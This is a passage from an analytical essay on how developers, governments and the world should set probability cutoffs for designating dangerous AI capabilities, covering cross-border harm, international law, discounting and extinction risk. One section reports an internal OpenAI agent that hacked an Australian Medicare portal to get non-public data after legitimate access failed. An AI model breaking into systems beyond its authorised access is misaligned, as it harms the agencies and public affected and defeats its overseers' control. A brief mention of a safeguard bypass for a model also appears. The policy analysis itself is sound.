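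According to Robinson and colleagues, the Department of Homeland Security often avoids the dispute by calculating how much a rule would have to reduce the risk of attack for its benefits to equal its costs. Officials then judge whether the rule could achieve that. A developer could do the same with the value per death, just as it can start from the probability instead of estimating H. At a probability of 5%, its board would only have to decide whether preventing a death is worth at least $23m and defend its answer in public.

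## Harm that crosses borders: national and global cutoffs

A government that regulates a developer will count some harms that the company ignores, but it may count only those that fall on its own residents. Let c be the fraction of H, the harm of a miss, that a country's residents bear, and let d be their fraction of L, the loss from over-designation. The cutoff that minimises the country's own expected loss is

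dL/(dL + cH)

This is the private cutoff again, with a country in place of the company.

Suppose the developer's home country bears 20% of the harm and 80% of the loss. If all the developer's owners live there, half of that harm and three-quarters of that loss fall on the developer. The country's cutoff is 0.8/10.8, or 7.4%, compared with 10.7% for the developer and 1.96% for the world. In odds, these cutoffs are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02, so a home government that served its residents perfectly would correct only 40% of the developer's error.

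At a probability of 5%, the home country expects to lose $0.5bn without a designation and $0.76bn with one, so it does not designate the model. Everyone else expects to lose $2bn without a designation and $0.19bn with one.

### Which countries would be stricter

Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the figure is probably below 10%. An epidemic would also reach countries with few users. The shares in this table are invented but follow that pattern.

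| | Share of H | Share of L | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 20% | 80% | 7.4% |
| Rich countries with many users | 30% | 15% | 1.0% |
| Poorer countries with few users | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| World | 100% | 100% | 1.96% |

The average of the groups' odds, weighted by each group's share of the harm, equals the world's odds. So whenever the home country demands more proof than the world should, some other country would want to demand less than the world should. The poorer countries' share of the harm is based on counting a death equally everywhere, and it shrinks if the analyst values lives by income.

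A country that hosts a rival developer may profit when a foreign model is restricted. If so, its share of L is negative and it would favour designation at any probability. Its opinion of the evidence therefore deserves some suspicion.

A country that cannot impose a stricter cutoff on a foreign developer can still ban the model at home, but this gives it little protection, because an attacker elsewhere can use the model to start an epidemic that reaches the country. Suppose the rich countries in the table agree on a ban that costs their residents the same $150m if the model is harmless, but averts only 5% of their $15bn share of the harm. Their cutoff for the ban is 0.15/0.9, or 16.7%, nearly 17 times the 1% at which they would like the developer to act. They may also lack access to the test results needed to estimate the probability that the model is dangerous.

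### The social cost of carbon

Climate policy has faced the same choice, and there are official estimates for both options. The *social cost of carbon* is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to judge whether regulations are worth their cost.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared two administrations' estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and estimated about $50. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and estimated about $7. Both figures are in 2018 dollars and use a 3% discount rate, so the difference comes almost entirely from whose damage was counted. The Biden administration went back to counting global damage. It issued an interim figure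 of $51 in 2021 and a revised figure of $190 in 2023, which also used newer models and a lower discount rate. President Trump withdrew the interagency estimates in January 2025.

Those two estimates imply a national share of 14% of the harm from carbon. If a country bore the same share of the harm from an AI capability, and all of the loss from over-designation, its cutoff in the running case would be 12.5%, which is higher than the developer's.

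Supporters of the domestic figure argue that a government acts for the people who elect and fund it. In guidance issued in 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report any foreign effects separately. Economists and lawyers who favour the global figure have three main replies, all of which apply to AI with some changes.

Reciprocity can give a country a self-interested reason to count harm abroad. Suppose two countries each host a developer, and a miss by either company would harm both countries equally. Each country bears 80% of the loss from restricting its own company's model and 20% of the loss from restricting the other's. If both models have a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, neither government wants to designate its own, because that would save its residents $0.63bn but cost them $0.78bn. If neither acts, each country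 expects to lose $1.25bn. If both act, each loses $0.98bn. This reason applies only if the other country reciprocates, and it doesn't extend to harm in countries that have nothing to offer in return.

*Spillbacks* are harms abroad that also hurt the home country, through trade, disease, financial panic or war. A careful domestic estimate should already include them, but analysts easily leave them out. If every dollar of harm abroad costs the home country another 10 cents, its loss from a miss rises from $10bn to $14bn and its cutoff falls from 7.4% to 5.4%. Spillbacks matter more for an infectious disease than for an attack on one country's power grid.

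The last reply is that a state has a duty not to harm outsiders, whatever it gets in return. Accepting this doesn't require thinking that a government owes foreigners as much as its own citizens. At a probability of 5%, the home country saves $0.26bn by not designating, at a cost to foreigners of $1.81bn, so it should designate if it values a dollar lost abroad at more than about 14 cents. I think this is the most persuasive of the three replies, because it requires giving only a little weight to foreigners' losses. Most people who oppose spending their taxes on foreigners would still object if a neighbour saved a dollar by causing them seven dollars of damage.

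### What states owe each other

International law has recognised a duty of this kind since Canada and the United States went to arbitration over a smelter. In the 1930s, fumes from the private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged land in Washington State. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let fumes from its territory injure another state, when the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

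That standard of proof is demanding. If it means a probability of 75%, applying it to dangerous capabilities would mean treating a miss as only a third as bad as an over-designation. But the tribunal was judging fumes that people could already measure, and later law on preventing harm requires less certainty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on prevention in 2001. They cover activities with either a low probability of disastrous harm or a high probability of significant harm. Under them, states should weigh an activity's advantages to the host country against the potential harm to others, which is close to comparing pH with (1 − p)L. However, the articles apply only to harm through physical consequences, which would include an engineered epidemic but perhaps not stolen data.

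The duty is one of *due diligence*: a state must make a proper effort but need not guarantee success. The International Court of Justice applied it to climate change in 2025. According to Bankes's summary of the opinion, states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction from causing significant harm. CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* says that the conduct of private companies is relevant to whether a state has met the duty. Courts judge diligence objectively, according to a commentary published by Columbia Law School, so a government cannot simply declare its own efforts sufficient. The Institute of International Law (2025), in a resolution on areas outside any state's jurisdiction, made the required care depend on the probability and degree of risk, and called for precaution where harm may be serious or irreversible.

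None of these texts sets a numerical cutoff, but they make the home country's 7.4% hard to defend, because that figure leaves out the cross-border harm that the duty covers.

### Applying the duty to AI, and where attribution fails

Scholars have begun to extend these rules to states that host AI developers. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to states, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even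 without scientific certainty about the risk.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. A more practical difficulty is that "lack of certainty is no excuse" rules out a cutoff near 100%, but a government still has to compare the two errors to choose between 1% and 10%.

An injured state would also have to connect the harm to the host state. The connection is clear if the host state's own agency runs the AI system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, a 2026 paper, notes that international rules on state responsibility treat a state organ's conduct as the state's, whatever carried out the individual action. A private developer's conduct counts as the state's only in special circumstances, such as when the state directs or effectively controls it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose staff wrote the Just Security article,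 adds that international law does not directly bind companies.

The injured state can instead complain that the host failed to supervise the company. It would have to show what reasonable supervision would have prevented and that the harm was foreseeable, which Just Security describes as doubtful when an agent behaves unpredictably. If a criminal in a third country used the model, that adds another step between the host's failure and the harm. An international court also usually needs both states' consent to hear the case. Canada consented in the smelter dispute, but a country that hosts a leading AI company might not.

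### The Australian Medicare files

A case from June 2026 would have tested these rules if the harm had been larger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

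OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the responsible agency's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the message the next day, and it reached the prime minister's office a week later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

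The damage seems to have been slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

Redress has been mostly political. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and is considering whether anyone committed a crime. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and described new internal controls. Australia also plans AI safety legislation in 2027. A claim against the United States under the Trail Smelter rule would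 probably have failed because the injury was not serious.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI rather than any state decided whether this agent was safe enough to run. The relevant cutoff was therefore OpenAI's, and nothing obliged the company to give Australian losses their full weight. The delay shows the same incentive. Each week OpenAI spent checking protected it from the embarrassment of a mistaken report, but left the agency running a portal with a flaw it didn't know about and someone else could have found.

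### The June export controls

A week before the Medicare intrusion, the US government had itself restricted two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control directive received on 12 June suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying.

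National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government cited national security, but Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, officials allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

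Officials published no estimate of harm or loss, so one can only infer from the order whose harm and losses they considered. The order separated people by nationality, which makes sense if the government was worried about foreign attackers harming Americans and gave little weight to what foreign users would lose. It makes less sense as a way to prevent harm in general, since an American criminal could have used the same trick.

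A government can be too quick to impose a restriction aimed at foreigners. Suppose that a needless restriction would cost $1bn, of which foreign users bear $0.7bn, and that foreign attackers with access would do $50bn of harm, of which $30bn falls on the home country. The home country's cutoff is then 0.3/30.3, or 1%, about half the global cutoff. So a government that is too slow to restrict a model for everyone could still be too quick to restrict it for foreigners. Americans lost access too, so the order cost the country more than it would have if it had affected only foreigners.

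Anthropic's draft federal bill would make such orders harder to issue. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could do so.

### Benefits cross borders too

The June order illustrates a general objection to the claim that national governments are too lenient. Foreigners use American models, and patients anywhere can benefit from a drug that an American model helped find. A government that ignores these benefits to foreigners may restrict too much. As with a developer, its cutoff is too low whenever its share of the loss, d, is smaller than its share of the harm, c.

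In the surveys described earlier, American users valued AI tools at roughly ten times what the companies earned from consumers. If foreign users gain as much relative to what they pay, the foreign share of L could be far larger than the foreign share of sales. In a cyber case, where most targets might be at home, c could be 0.7 and d only 0.5, which would make the national cutoff 1.4%.

The objection is weaker for a danger that spreads worldwide. If the home country bears 20% of the harm, its cutoff is too low only if it bears less than 20% of the loss. The developer alone bears 60% of the loss in the running case, so the country's share could fall below 20% only if foreigners owned most of the developer, or if the developer's share of the loss were near the bottom of the plausible range given earlier.

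Anyone who counts foreign harm should also count foreign benefits. A US appeals court considered a similar issue in 2016, when makers of commercial refrigerators argued that the Department of Energy had compared global climate benefits with only national costs. The court upheld the department's rule, partly because the manufacturers had not identified any global costs that it had left out. An AI company could easily identify such costs, such as the benefits that people abroad would lose if a capability were restricted.

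### Market access and the US-China talks

Foreign governments can sometimes press developers to take them into account by making safeguards a condition of selling in their market, as the EU does with rules backed by fines. In the running case, a developer at a probability of 5% saves $0.32bn by not designating the capability. If a group of countries would shut it out for this and the lost sales would exceed $0.32bn, it should designate. A group with a large enough market can apply this pressure without winning a case in court.

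However, the condition must also cover the developer's conduct outside the group. If the developer can satisfy it by adding safeguards only for customers inside the group, attackers elsewhere will still have the unprotected model. But the developer's home government will see a broader rule as interference. Cyprus Mail notes that Washington had already criticised Australia over earlier rules for technology firms. Sales conditions also miss purely internal activity, where the Medicare intrusion began, unless they cover testing as well as products. The countries with the lowest cutoffs in the table also have the fewest customers to withhold.

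Talks between the two leading AI powers could affect decisions that foreign market rules cannot. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

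Shared testing methods would help both governments estimate p, but would not alone make either count the other's losses. The incident channel comes closer to doing that, and it needs its own cutoff for when to send a warning. Suppose a false warning costs the sender $10m in embarrassment, and failing to send a true one costs the other country $1bn. If the sender counts both countries' losses, it should warn when the probability of danger reaches about 1%. If it counts only its own, it has no reason to warn unless it expects warnings in return or fears the consequences of being caught staying silent.

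In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for an alert through the planned US-China channel. He says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

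The two countries have since agreed on one substantive point. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. As the reciprocity argument holds, rivals can make such narrow agreements because each gains from the other's restraint.

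Even a complete agreement between the United States and China would leave out most of the world. If China bore 15% of the harm and 2% of the loss from an American model, a cutoff that counted both countries' residents would be 4.5%. That improves on 7.4% but is still more than twice the global figure, because 65% of the harm would fall on countries outside the agreement.

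## Future generations, discounting and extinction

Future generations cannot take part in agreements between governments, but missing a dangerous capability could leave them poorer or prevent them from existing. Counting them raises H, the harm of a miss, by an amount that depends on how heavily distant losses are discounted and whether it counts as a loss if people are never born.

### The Ramsey rule

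Economists compare losses at different dates by *discounting* the later ones, which means reducing them by some percentage for each year of delay. The usual formula for that percentage is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who wrote about saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate. The *rate of pure time preference*, δ, is the rate at which a loss is discounted only because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η, as in Martin and Pindyck's formula, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar matters half as much to somebody who is twice as rich. The term ηg discounts future money because the people who receive it will probably need it less.

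With δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, the discount rate is 1.4%. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use higher rates, 3% and 7%.

Suppose that a missed capability would cause a further $1.8tn of expected damage a century from now, perhaps because an engineered disease would still be circulating. At a discount rate of 1.4%, compounded continuously, that damage is worth $450bn today. Including it raises H in the running case from $50bn to $500bn and lowers the social cutoff from 1.96% to 0.2%. The table shows how much this result depends on the discount rate.

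| Discount rate | Value today of $1tn of harm in 100 years | Social cutoff with the added future damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $247bn | 0.2% |
| 3% | $50bn | 0.7% |
| 7% | $0.9bn | 1.9% |

Restricting a harmless model can also have lasting effects. If it slowed research enough to cost future people $9bn in today's money, L would be $10bn, and the cutoff at the lowest rate would return to 1.96%. Including future harms in H but leaving lost future benefits out of L makes the cutoff too low.

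Future deaths should also be discounted at a lower rate than future dollars, because the value of a statistical life rises with income, which offsets some or all of ηg. If that value rises in proportion to income and η is 1, the increase cancels ηg and only δ remains. At Stern's δ of 0.1%, discussed below, 1,000 deaths a century from now count as much as 905 deaths now. At the 1.4% rate, they would count as much as 247.

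### Companies and investors

A developer discounts at the return its investors demand, which has nothing to do with what anyone owes future people. If that return is 10% a year, compounded continuously, $1tn of damages payable in a century costs the company the equivalent of about $45m today, so a law that made it pay in full would barely affect its decisions.

The difference in discount rates also matters over shorter periods. Suppose the harm in the running case arrives five years after the release, while the loss from over-designation is immediate. At a discount rate of 10%, the developer's $5bn stake has a present value of $3bn, and its cutoff rises from 10.7% to 16.5%. At 3%, society's cutoff rises only from 1.96% to 2.3%. Investors who expect to sell before the harm arrives have even less reason to take it into account.

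If the developer pays for none of the extra $450bn, its cutoff stays at 10.7% while society's falls to 0.2%. The odds at the developer's cutoff are then 60 times those at society's, instead of six times.

### The dispute over δ

Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. The economist Nicholas Stern took nearly the same position in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) notes that the review's strong conclusions depend on a δ of about zero and an η of 1.

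Stern's δ was 0.1% rather than zero because future people might not exist. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% adds up to 9.5% over a century, so there is a 90.5% chance that people will be alive to enjoy a benefit a century away. This is a good reason to discount, but it makes δ awkward to use for decisions that affect extinction risk. A policy that halved the yearly risk would also halve δ. It would lengthen humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000, which would double its value if each year of survival were equally valuable. An analyst who kept δ fixed would miss this gain.

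William Nordhaus, Stern's best-known critic, argued that δ and η should together produce a discount rate close to the returns people earn on their savings. Otherwise a government could pass over ordinary investments that would leave future people better off. In 2007 he used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With 2% growth, these give a rate of 5.5%, so $1tn in a century is worth $4bn today.

Nordhaus's argument is strong when the alternative to preventing a harm is to invest the money and compensate the victims, but nobody can set up a fund to compensate the victims of extinction. Market rates also show only how living people trade off their own consumption over time, because the unborn don't take part in those markets. However, δ explains only a third of the difference between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his other figures, his rate would still have been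 4.1%.

Martin Weitzman also argued, in work that began in the late 1990s, that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose that 1.4% and 7% are equally likely to be correct. The average present value of a $1tn loss a century away is then $124bn, equivalent to using a single rate of 2.1%. Averaging the two rates to get 4.2% would give only $15bn. The equivalent single rate falls from 3.8% for a loss ten years away to 1.7% for one 200 years away, because the higher rate reduces the present value of distant losses to almost nothing, so the average depends almost entirely on the lower rate. The economist Christian Gollier objected that averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite result. He and Weitzman later agreed that the long-run rate should decline once the calculation allows for risk properly.

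For most designations this dispute matters little, since a cyberattack or an ordinary epidemic does most of its damage within a few years.

### Extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He expected most people to think the greatest difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and the Earth might remain habitable for at least a billion years.

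Parfit's conclusion follows easily from the *total view*, on which an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare, whoever has it. On this view, preventing a good life from beginning is a loss comparable to ending one. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed. Killing the last 1% would then add about 80 million deaths to the roughly 8 billion already dead. Many people hold a view in between. They don't count missing lives one by one, but they would regret the end of science, music and everything else that people have built.

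Suppose a missed capability adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which designation would avert. That is 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now. Valuing each at $14.2m, regardless of where they live, adds $114bn to H and lowers the cutoff in the running case to 0.6%. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, and we value each at the same amount, H rises by another $14.2tn and the cutoff falls to 0.007%. The second figure is much less secure. We can't ask unborn people what they would pay to exist, so giving their lives the same value is a moral judgement that can't be based on wage studies.

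### Delay against risk

The second calculation also leaves L unchanged, which is unfair to the case against slowing progress. If the future contains a trillion people, slower progress may make many of them worse off.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) compares the loss from delaying space settlement with the loss from extinction. Every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives. Extinction is far worse because it eliminates all of a very long future, rather than a small part of it. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

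To apply this to a designation, let T be the number of years the future would last, with every year equally valuable. Let ε be the chance of extinction that designation averts if the capability is present, and let d be the time by which designation sets back progress whether or not it is present. Designating saves a fraction pε of the future in expectation and loses a fraction d/T. The cutoff is therefore

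d/(εT)

The number of people in the future drops out of the formula because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. The result depends on how long the future is compared with the delay. The table keeps ε at one in a million and leaves out all other gains and losses.

| Length of the future | Cutoff if progress slips by an hour | Cutoff if progress slips by a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 11% | Never designate |
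| 1 million years | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1 billion years | 0.00001% | 0.0003% |

Restricting one company's model for a month would set civilisation back by less than a month, and the delay could be as short as an hour, because most research would continue with other models.

Bostrom recognised that people who care only about the present generation should give more weight to speed, since some of that generation will die before the benefits arrive. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each day of delay means 17,000 more deaths, compared with 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A designation that delayed this progress by a day would therefore not be worth making even if the capability were certain. With a delay of an hour, the cutoff probability would be about 9%.

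### The dismal theorem

All these cutoffs are above zero because H is finite. Weitzman's 2009 paper gives conditions under which a similar quantity is infinite, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

He begins with a version of the Ramsey rule that allows for uncertain growth. If growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, uncertainty lowers the discount rate by ½η²s². With s at 2% and η at 2, the reduction is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so economists can usually ignore it if they know s.

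In practice they have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, few of which are disasters. Once the calculation allows for this, the bell curve becomes a distribution with *fat tails*, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse. The value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing, and in the worst part of the distribution it rises faster than the probability falls. The amount people should give up today for one certain unit of future consumption is then infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data changes this result.

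Weitzman keeps the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, below which everybody dies, and linking it to a parameter like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. If avoiding a small risk of that outcome is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption for each unit of risk, and η is 2, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance that everybody dies. As the parameter grows, the amount of present consumption worth giving up for an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit.

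The corresponding case for a designation is an infinite H with a finite L. The cutoff is then zero, so the developer must designate every model that has any chance of being dangerous, even the spelling checker, as under minimax. Testing becomes pointless because no test result can reduce a positive probability to zero.

If H is enormous but finite, tests can justify not declaring a model dangerous even when the stakes are far larger than the world economy, but only if the model cannot hide its abilities. In Kaur's example, with even prior odds and an unacceptable harm rate of 1 in 100, a cost ratio of a trillion requires 5,485 clean trials, about six times as many as a ratio of 100. Even a 1% chance of concealment, however, limits the reduction in the odds to a factor of 100.

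Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and admitted he didn't know the full answer. He listed biotechnology and runaway computer systems among the handful of dangers the theorem might apply to, and wanted analysts to judge each case by how much they already know about its worst outcomes. He worried less about genetically modified crops, for example, because evolution had already tried countless genetic combinations. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

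By his standard, a model with an ability that no earlier system had should cause more concern than a model slightly more capable than one that millions of people have used without disaster.

### Escaping a cutoff of zero

The most direct way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to deny that any outcome is infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that Weitzman's utility function would have society spend $10tn to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. Nobody behaves like this or thinks they should. Nordhaus also shows that the theorem requires very fat tails or extreme risk aversion, and he finds that the tails of past collapses in consumption are not fat enough. That history is less reassuring about a new technology, which may cause disasters unlike any in the record.

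If there is a limit on how bad an outcome can be, the cutoff is above zero but depends on that limit. Suppose the world consumes $80tn a year and a missed capability adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If people value avoiding extinction at 100 times a year's consumption, this adds $8bn to H, and the cutoff in the running case is 1.7%. The cutoff falls to 0.8% at 1,000 times and to about 0.001% at a million times. Weitzman anticipated this difficulty, writing that removing the infinity leaves a very large number whose size depends on assumptions that nobody understands well.

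Another solution is to treat probabilities below some level as zero. People often do this, and the developer would then not have to designate the spelling checker. Weitzman objected that a small and imprecise probability is not zero, and that any cutoff for ignoring one is arbitrary. The rule also lets risks accumulate. If developers ignore every risk of extinction below one in a million, and over the years make 10,000 decisions that each carry a risk of 0.9 in a million, the total risk is about 0.9%. A regulator could avoid this by applying the rule to all such decisions together, but the total might then be too large to ignore.

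Nordhaus's most useful objection to the dismal theorem is that it leaves out what policy can do about the risk. An asteroid may threaten an unlimited loss, but that loss has no bearing on what to do if nothing can stop the largest asteroids. Similarly, declaring an AI capability dangerous averts little of the extinction risk if a rival's model would bring the same danger.

This lowers H in proportion when the loss is finite. It doesn't help when the loss is infinite, because averting even a billionth of an infinite loss is still worth an infinite amount. It also raises the possibility that designation increases the risk, since restricting a model might delay a vaccine or drive users to a less careful company. If both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss, H and L are both infinite and their ratio is undefined. Weitzman saw the same problem in climate policy, where nuclear power and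 geoengineering also have fat tails. It is then more sensible to compare the probabilities of extinction under each choice, which are always finite.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes common assumptions about how large a future humanity can expect. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk is 1% a century, the figures are 99 and 100. In both cases, removing this century's risk adds only one century, so people who think the danger is high in every century cannot also claim that reducing it now is worth billions of years. Thorstad adds that large estimates of future population assume that people will fill whatever space is available, although birth rates have been falling.

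With a 20% risk in each century, T in the earlier formula is 500 years, and a designation that delayed progress by an hour would have a cutoff of 23%. To justify a much lower cutoff, people have to believe that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall almost to zero. Some economists take this "time of perils" idea seriously. Even a 1% chance that humanity reaches safety and then lasts 100 million years gives an average T of about a million years, which brings the cutoff back to roughly 0.01%. Thorstad's argument therefore makes the cutoff depend on beliefs about risk in later centuries, for which there is hardly any evidence.

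### Answers that don't need distant generations

Some economists get finite answers without estimating how many people will ever live. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In his simple model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American today, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Society should use the AI until the multiple reaches ten, when a 1% chance of losing a year of life offsets the benefit of 10% growth. Population size and the discount rate cancel out, as the number of future people did in the earlier formula.

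How long society should use the AI depends heavily on η. If η is 1, society should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If η is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all.

Jones's second model treats the risk of extinction from AI as a single gamble at the outset. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate may halve. The discount rate, excluding mortality, is 1%. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

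| η | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, extra consumption soon adds little to welfare. Even infinite consumption would raise the middle figure in the first column only to 7.1%. Longer lives don't lose value this way, so they justify far more risk. Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only growth, but raises it if AI also halves the death rate, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. Jones finds that the acceptable risk can then exceed 90%.

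These figures are limits on the acceptable probability of extinction, not cutoffs for designation. If a capability has a 10% chance of causing extinction when present, a limit of 4.9% would allow a 49% chance that it is present. But Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas a designation may only delay a release while the developer adds safeguards. He acknowledges that waiting may be better if it lowers the risk. A forum post that extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause for safety work and finds that economic growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

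Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what protection is worth to people already alive. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. With a life valued at $10m, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%.

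Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. So even a model that generally supports heavy spending can imply spending nothing on a particular safeguard that doesn't work. Including one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the baseline optimum to 29.5% of GDP.

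Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using US regulators' standard methods. They consider a $400bn programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If the programme lowers the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7m and discounting at 7% for ten years gives a benefit of $646bn. About $517bn of this goes to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the programme's cost.

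The weakest input is the 0.1 points. They argue that this figure is easy to reach because the programme would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that fit the evidence, but this is their judgement, not a measurement. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the programme would fail their test on these assumptions, although they think 0.5 points is more likely and consider their other inputs deliberately cautious.

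At their valuation, designation would avert $50bn of harm to living Americans if it removed about a 1-in-10,000 chance of a global catastrophe. With L at $1bn, that gives the running case's social cutoff of about 2% without counting foreigners or unborn people. A cutoff that low for a capability that could plausibly kill billions therefore doesn't require any particular view about the distant future.

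A cutoff of 0.2% depends on counting harm to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot act on the full longtermist case, which holds that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk. They would let governments pay for the distant future only as far as present citizens are willing. In the running case with $450bn of future harm, designating a model at a probability of 1% costs the living an expected $0.99bn and saves them $0.5bn, while saving future people $4.5bn. A government that wanted the 0.2% cutoff would have to persuade its voters to pay the $0.49bn difference.

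## The cost ratios implied by developers' own decisions

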